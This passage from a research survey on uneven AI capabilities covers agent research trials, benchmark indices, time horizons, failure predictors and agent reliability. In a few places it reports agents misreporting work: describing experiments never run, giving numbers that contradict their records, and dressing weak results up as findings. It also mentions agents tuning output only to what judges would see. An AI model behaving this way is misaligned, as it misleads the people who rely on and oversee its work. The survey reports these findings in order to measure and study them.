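Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study on which all three worked. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' two results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

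The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these failures.

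The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The study also covered only two projects. Still, the same agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research, which is good evidence of a gap between the two in mid-2026. The study can't show that the gap is growing, because that would require running the same test on successive models.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar outcome from a larger test. Nine frontier agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none of the follow-ups met all the conditions set by scientists working on the same questions. Of the 135, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

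A checkable score isn't always enough, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents could measure their progress, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Part of the difficulty of research may therefore be finding a new idea, even when there is a way to score it.

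### Practice and real work

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains the unevenness with the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a robot moves from a simulation to the physical world. Lee describes how the company Figure trained robots to walk in simulation, gathering years' worth of practice in a few hours, after which a real robot could walk without adjustments. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because a hammer, unlike a floor, reacts to the robot. It shifts in the hand, and a slightly wrong simulation can teach a grip that fails on a real hammer.

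Lee thinks Go, programming and mathematics resemble walking in being relatively easy to simulate. The rules of Go are the same in practice and in a match, and a programming language works the same way in training as in a company. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But nearly every white-collar job involves other people, who are even harder to simulate than hammers.

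This argument differs from the one about checkable answers, although both apply to mathematics and code. In a price negotiation, the final price is easy to check, but a developer would need a realistic opponent for the model to practise against. A short story needs no opponent, but it is hard to score. The innkeeper in the fantasy game has both problems, because players react to what it says and a good conversation has no answer key.

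Agents sometimes succeed in real settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. Most of the work was programming, which Lee would expect to transfer well.

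### A network that has the information and still fails

A model may remain uneven even after plenty of training on the right task. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward, on a game with two layers. In each round, the network receives four weights, each in one of five slots. The lower layer is the total weight in each slot. The upper layer is a hidden switch controlled only by the total in slot 1. A high total turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged.

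When the switch is off, the next total in slot 1 will be low, middling or high with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The network has to predict these probabilities, and in the basic version it is not given the totals.

Tsiokos examined the trained network with a probe, a simple classifier used to read a quantity from the network's internal state. The probe recovered the slot-1 total 97–98% of the time, but recovered the other totals, which the task didn't need, only 5–10% of the time. Before training, it had recovered those other totals 24–37% of the time, so they had become harder to read.

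The average error was below 0.0003 bits, well under Tsiokos's pass mark of 0.01. He then constructed histories that began with a high or low total and continued with up to eight middling ones, so that the network had to keep track of the switch. In the worst cases, its odds were off by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the difference between the correct odds for the two switch settings, so the error was as large as getting the switch backwards. In ordinary play, eight middling totals in a row come up about once in 65,000 tries, so mistakes on such sequences hardly affect the average.

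So far this looks like thin coverage again. But when Tsiokos added such histories to the training, none of nine networks passed all his tests. Other experiments, with identical training data, point to further causes:

- Some networks learned to report the totals as well, mostly correctly, but their predictions didn't draw on the reports. Feeding the reports into the predictions reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17.
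- When networks received the exact totals in one numerical format, they misread between 10 and 317 boards. In another format, they misread at most two.
- Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on the prediction alone. After a single update, they got all the totals right on at most 13 of 128 boards.

This is a toy study by a single author, using networks of about 40,000 parameters and three runs per condition. Some of the failures remain unexplained. Tsiokos leaves open whether the results bear on large models, calling that "a test to run".

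### Can developers close any gap they target?

Lee believes that developers know how to reach superhuman performance on any task they can replicate in a training environment. The grammar experiment supports a modest version of this claim, since a few thousand sentences fixed or reduced most of the weaknesses. Developers are also finding ways to train on tasks without an answer key. Judging work is often easier than producing it, so the method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria. A model can learn to score well on a fixed rubric without getting better, much as Mollick's agents improved only the twelve views that the judges would see. Human judges preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original's 70.5% of the time, and its results on a medical benchmark also improved. The method needed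 no new data or human annotation.

That is progress on tasks that verifiable rewards leave out, so the gap can narrow. But beating the original model is much easier than matching a good novelist, and the ninth grammar category shows that a weakness can persist even when it is targeted.

How easily developers can close the gaps also depends on how many there are. If tasks fall into a few dozen broad families, and training on part of a family improves the rest, developers could address the families one at a time. If there are thousands of small, unrelated gaps, developers would have to find each one before fixing it, and users of an open-ended product will keep running into new ones. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Training on mathematics improves performance on a wide range of other tasks, but training on SQL does little for mathematics.

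### What would tell the causes apart

If thin coverage causes the failures, they should be more common on rarer material, whether or not anyone can check the answers, and a few well-chosen examples should fix many of them. If verifiable rewards cause them, the gap between mathematics and fiction should widen during that stage of training, which a developer could see by testing copies of the model saved before and after it. If the cause is a sim-to-real gap, the model should do worse at the same task in real use, as when a sales agent persuades simulated customers but not real ones. If the failures are the kind Tsiokos found, a probe should be able to read the necessary information from the model even when it answers wrongly, or an earlier copy should have a skill that a later one has lost.

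*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A program can check a count of mugs, and models can practise counting them without a simulated customer. Too little training on such pictures, or a fault in how the models process images, would therefore explain these failures better than a lack of checkable answers.

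## Benchmark studies: how uneven models are and whether success can be predicted

A model may score 90% on one test and 60% on another because the second test is harder, so researchers need a way to compare scores on different tasks before they can measure unevenness. Designers also need to predict how the model will handle requests that nobody has tried. Most of the evidence on both unevenness and predictability comes from benchmarks, which record thousands of successes and failures on known tasks.

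### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues make unlike tasks comparable by using people as the yardstick. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score, which is 0 for a model that matches the human average and 1 for a model that is one standard deviation better. Models are so far ahead of people at some tasks that a single result could swamp the rest, so the method clips every z-score to a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

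J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i, and z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores.

The paper's worked example uses two tests: AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average ± standard deviation) | 6.24 ± 3.5 | 0 | 64.2% ± 22.8 | 0 | |
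| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles, so its index is lower. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores: (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 for the older model and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 for the newer one. The example illustrates the method but can't show that Gemini models are becoming smoother, since another pair of tests might have given the opposite result. Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later research.

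The tests themselves can also make a model look uneven. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, although it made no mistakes on either. Clipping can hide unevenness. A model more than three standard deviations above the human mean on every task would have an index of 0, even if it were far better at some tasks than at others.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of task list: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the tasks people actually use AI for. A list of cognitive abilities has about ten to twenty entries, which is short enough to publish with a model. One European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000. On a short list, splitting a bill three ways and splitting it after one traveller has paid for the wine would both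 count as arithmetic. If a model failed at only one of them, the only effect on its index would come from a slightly lower arithmetic score.

### Why most scores rise together

A model's abilities are related, so its score in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its score in programming. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each benchmark, a fitted curve predicts a model's score from its position on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, these predictions match the real scores very well.

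Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures how similarly different benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Across pairs of 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Part of this agreement arises because some of the models were released years apart. One of the data series runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order.

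The *Claudiness* analysis also found the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captured the most variation among models. This sum gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation. A second, much smaller pattern, of borderline statistical significance, separated models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

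Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common factor. One underlying ability may drive scores on all the benchmarks, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may be improving them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the second explanation is right, developers have to improve each ability separately, and models will stay weak in areas that nobody works on.

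Neither explanation rules out a jagged frontier. These correlations only show that models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, while jaggedness is how much a single model's performance varies from task to task. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on contest mathematics and 20%, 30% and 40% on counting objects in pictures. The two tests rank the models identically, so the correlation is perfect, but every model scores 50 points lower on counting.

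The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks by the abilities they require, adds that a statistical search for common factors can find only abilities in which models differ. It therefore misses any ability that a whole generation of models lacks. The team considers it inconsistent to believe both that language models have one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. The example of the three models suggests that the two beliefs are compatible, but the team's point about missing abilities still holds.

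A single scale works less well when it includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models show the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore uses four scales and places nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on each. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, and about level with skilled generalists at agentic work. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but were still behind experts.

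According to the post, the scientific lead mostly reflects breadth of recall, and the other results are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average adult on abstract puzzles.

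Progress has also been uneven over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, with those models improving two to three times as fast as others. These three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, which fits the idea of a growing gap between checkable and open-ended work. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is also scored by a program but showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. Whether a task can be checked may therefore matter less than how closely it resembles what a model was trained on, although the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

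### Tasks that the strongest agents still fail

*CWE-bench* (2026) tested eleven agents on 250 computer-security tasks, four times each. The researchers analysed the results with the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, both on one scale, and sets the chance of success at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The top group, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, had a predicted 77% chance on the task of median difficulty. A middle group of two agents had a 61% chance, and the other five had a 42% chance. Even the strongest agent had a predicted chance below 50% on 66 of the 250 tasks (between 48 and 78, allowing for sampling error).

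These figures show that leading models still commonly failed at hard but well-specified tasks in October 2026. They are less informative about jaggedness, because the Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. If GPT-6 Astra fails at a task that weaker agents do easily, the Rasch model attributes the failure to chance.

### Time horizons and dependable use

Another way to rank tasks is by how long they take people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and security tasks and records their times. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures human working time, and agents usually finish much faster when they succeed.

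Mineault and colleagues report that, by this measure, frontier models went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 240-fold increase. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Better models than Mythos have appeared since, so METR has partly run out of tasks hard enough to measure them.

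A model that fails half the time is of little use to someone who needs the work done. We can estimate how much shorter tasks must be for the model to become dependable by making the simplest assumption, a constant failure rate, which means that every additional minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the chance of success on a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/16). The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 90% on tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes, and 99% on tasks of 14 minutes.

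Mineault and colleagues checked this assumption by dividing each model's 80% horizon by its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate gives a ratio of about 0.32. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were close to that, but the ratio has been about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos, and it is 0.04 for people. The researchers treat the drop as an improvement. A low ratio means that the chance of success declines slowly as tasks get longer, as one would expect of workers who notice their mistakes and recover.

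For a designer who wants dependable results, however, a lower ratio is worse if the 50% horizon stays the same. At a ratio of 0.2, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, compared with 5 hours under a constant failure rate. The slower decline raises success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon but lowers it on shorter ones. Models have become more dependable since GPT-4 because the whole success curve has stretched towards longer tasks, with little change in its shape.

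A jagged frontier could also produce a ratio of 0.2 by itself, even if the model never recovers from mistakes. Suppose such a model faces equal numbers of two kinds of task, each with a constant failure rate. Its chance of success halves with every 64 hours of task length on tasks that suit it and with every 2 hours on tasks that don't. Its 50% horizon is then 7.4 hours and its 80% horizon is 1.4 hours, a ratio of 0.19. The unsuitable tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the suitable ones keep the success rate up at long lengths.

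METR's results for GPT-5 provide some direct evidence of such a mixture. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks near the horizon, the 50% figure did not describe how often GPT-5 succeeded when it repeated the task, or anything a user could have noticed about the task beforehand. A designer who could recognise the tasks at which it always succeeded could rely on it for those tasks, even though they take people about two hours.

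METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort it. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. With a ratio of 0.2 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the logistic curve METR uses would put the 99% horizon at under 5 minutes instead of 14. The published figures have also become more sensitive to such choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the fitting method that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

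A time horizon measured on software tasks does not carry over to other work either. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable tasks. Its own tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when the work is messier.

### Rating what a task demands

Length is only one thing that makes a task hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks on 18 scales, most of them for abilities such as logical reasoning or for fields of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. In one classic puzzle, the solver must work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. Solving this puzzle might need level 4 in understanding other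 minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

One of the scales measures how unusual a task is, and another measures how long it is. The second separates a task's length from the level of skill it requires. For example, ten easy additions marked as one exercise are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, but they need no more mathematical skill.

The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, then ran 15 models on them. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has 2.

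Some apparent jaggedness disappears with this method. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning benchmark and below 15% on another. The two tests demand very different levels of ability. Other differences remain, as knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds.

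Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to forecast its results on individual questions. The predictors used the ratings plus a nineteenth scale for how hard an answer is to guess. The team compared these predictors with two others that used the question's text. One used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect the meaning of words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to make the same forecasts.

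They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first three rows of the table are averages over all 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
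|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Rated demands, GPT-4o only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Rated demands, OpenAI o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

On familiar material the three methods are nearly equal, but on new benchmarks the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. The demand ratings predict best there, and their probabilities stay close to the real success rates throughout. But they lose the most accuracy with reasoning models such as o1, the type that has since become standard. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to having too few questions hard enough to make such models fail. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed this first version.

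Microsoft says the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, however, the 0.88 for GPT-4o is an AUROC, not the share of correct forecasts, and it was measured on familiar tasks.

When a designer has strict accuracy requirements, a fall in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 greatly reduces the share of requests a product can answer. If a model answers 75% of requests correctly, the designer can let through only the requests with the best forecasts, so that 95% of the answers users receive are right. Assuming the forecasts for successes and for failures both follow bell curves of equal width, the product can answer about 39% of requests at an AUROC of 0.84, but only about 12% at 0.75. If the designer settles for 90% correct answers, the shares are 65% and 41%.

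### Predictors trained on past results

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a language model together with a predictor of its errors. It measures how many requests the pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that misses pedestrians only at night is safer than one that makes fewer mistakes at random moments, because the owner can avoid driving at night.

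The study paired 41 language models with 12 simple predictors, which judged from the text of a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. The researchers trained the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, and tested them on the rest. In most of the 492 pairs, the predictions were close to guessing, and only a few pairs reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept a good share of questions when the error limit was 20%, but that share fell drastically at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that the predictors had not trained on, and the best pairs on one benchmark were not the best on the other.

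These predictors were basic. Demand ratings gave better results, which shows that the text of a question contains more information than the basic predictors extracted. But the two studies are not directly comparable, because the questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. A predictor could score well on that collection partly by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

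Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show how badly this can mislead. They collected results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715, because it knew which agents were stronger. One that gave every task its benchmark's average difficulty reached 0.806, although it could not distinguish between any two tasks in the same benchmark. (The first of these problems doesn't affect Zhou and colleagues, who used a separate predictor for each language model.)

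They therefore tested whether a predictor could rank the tasks within a benchmark from easy to hard before any agent tried them. Its most useful input was how uncertain a small language model was about each word in a worked-out line of reasoning about the task. With all inputs combined, the rank correlation with actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark left out of its training. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the rankings. Krsteski and Meyer think the predictor could be useful for ranking additional tasks in a collection where agents have already tried many others. The equivalent in a product is a new request that resembles thousands in the logs.

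Coding agents are somewhat easier to predict. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) start from the Rasch model and estimate each task's difficulty from its contents. They split an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. For new tasks from four familiar coding benchmarks, their predictions had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 when using each agent's average success rate. On two benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, the best results were 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for the averages.

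Part of this success depends on information that nobody has when a request arrives, because the predictor could read the correct solution and the tests that the agent's code would have to pass. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, one version of the predictor had an AUROC of 0.85 with all of this information and 0.79 with only the problem statement. The method did best, at about 0.93, on new pairings of a language model and a scaffold attempting tasks that other agents had already tried. Predicting how a new agent will do on old tasks is therefore much easier than predicting how any agent will do on new tasks, and users of an open-ended product mostly bring new tasks.

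### Models' forecasts of their own success

A designer can also ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by collecting models' forecasts before they attempted 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than others. Only the Claude family showed a trend towards better forecasts. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that models couldn't work out a solution before giving their forecast.

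Models were still overconfident in 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks in a computer terminal from the task descriptions alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. On the harder one, all three lowered their forecasts, but their actual success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

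The study also reports Brier scores for the easier benchmark. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models between 0.30 and 0.40. The small models did worse than answering "50%" every time, which would score 0.25 without giving any information about which tasks will succeed.

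Overestimating accuracy by 13 points is enough to cause harm. If the rail company's assistant estimated its accuracy on fare questions at 93% when it was really 80%, it would answer them even when a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. In that case, answering is worthwhile only if accuracy is above 91%.

A designer can correct a steady bias like this by logging forecasts and results, then adjusting later forecasts to match. Adjustment can't help if the model gives fare questions and refund questions the same forecast, so the ability to tell them apart matters more than the bias. Asking for the forecast after the model has started work does not reliably improve that ability. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts made in advance tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews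 made after the work was done, though the difference was not always significant.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each job, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each job, the researchers told the model the outcome, and it could still see the full history. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back until it accepted about half, and its profits rose.

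All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, and their losses came from estimates that were too high. Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more cautious about accepting work, not because it got better at telling which jobs it could do.

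## Repeating, rewording and unfolding the same request

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of the tasks in a test. The first always succeeds at the same 80% and fails at the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish them, but a designer would have to treat them very differently.

Outcome consistency measures the difference. Let p be the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when exactly half of them succeed. Outcome consistency is the average score over all the tasks.

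| | Always the same 80% of tasks | 80% chance at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks passed four times out of four | 80% | 41% |
| Tasks passed at least once in four runs | 80% | 99.8% |
| Tasks passed in most of five runs | 80% | 94% |

Testing can map the abilities of the first agent only. The second agent has no map to draw, because every task is equally risky.

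But retries help only the second agent. If a program can check the result, as it often can with code, four attempts almost guarantee a success. Retrying doesn't help when each attempt has consequences, because an agent that wrongly pays out a refund on its first attempt can't take the money back on its second.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Real agents fall somewhere between these two, and it takes repeated runs to find out where. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. In τ-bench, the agent talks to an airline's simulated customers and changes their bookings. It passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, reading files and several steps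 of reasoning, each with one exact answer.

The team borrowed its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It has four parts, with twelve measures between them, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, when data arrives in a different format, and when the user words the request differently.
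- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination (whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails) and the Brier score, turned round so that higher is better.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations could do.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

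The team publishes results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares three agents on τ-bench, using the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
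| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to new data formats | 0.938 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

### Repeated runs

An agent that fails every time gets the same outcome consistency score as one that succeeds every time, which is how Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.761 with an accuracy of only 20.5%.

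The differences between the three agents are also smaller than they look when scores are given to three decimal places. The "clean" version of τ-bench has 26 tasks, because earlier researchers found errors in the other 24. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the percentages given here fit three runs, or 78 attempts per agent, of which GPT-5.5 passed 62. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, so each model's score differs from the next by one task.

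By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 of the tasks every time and failed two or three every time. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have had mixed results on about 13 tasks instead of five. On this benchmark, it was therefore much closer to the first of the two imaginary agents, and a designer could have found most of its weak spots by testing. Results probably vary more in everyday use, because the researchers removed one source of randomness where they could by setting the temperature, which controls how freely a model chooses among likely words, to zero.

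The evidence from GAIA is less clear. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 34.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.70, and a more accurate but less consistent agent with 74.7% and 0.64. Princeton's *Benchmark*, the overview page for GAIA, lists its top agent with 68.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84, which doesn't match any of the leading entries in *Consistency on GAIA*. The two pages may show different versions of the results. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is modest and that the newest models do not reliably improve it on both benchmarks.

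They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Whether that matters depends on the product. A bank that has to audit its agent's work wants the same steps every time. The studio with the innkeeper wants him to vary his greetings to players, as long as he always names the same king.

### Rewording and broken tools

To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In one version, a GAIA-style question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

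GPT-5.2's score of 0.872 means that rewording cut its accuracy on τ-bench from 60.3% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku lost no accuracy, though Haiku's was already low. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but a much larger effect on several of them on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. If they are right, rewording will cause the most trouble in open-ended products, where users' wording also varies most.

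However, the rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals. Another sample version of the Eiffel Tower question asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent two steps of reasoning. Such differences would make agents look more robust than they are.

The perfect scores for tool faults are less impressive than they look, because few faults reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls meet a simulated fault, such as a timeout. The test software then tries up to three times to recover, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so a fault reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. The test shows that agents can handle an occasional error message, but not how they would handle a long outage, such as a booking system being down all afternoon.

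### Confidence after the work is done

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence differed from its success rate by 67 percentage points on average, compared with 11 points for GPT-5.5.

Discrimination improved too. It is measured by AUROC, as it was for forecasts, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.411 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720. On GAIA, calibration also improved in recent models, but discrimination did not, and in some of the newest it got worse. These models got better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which of their answers were wrong.

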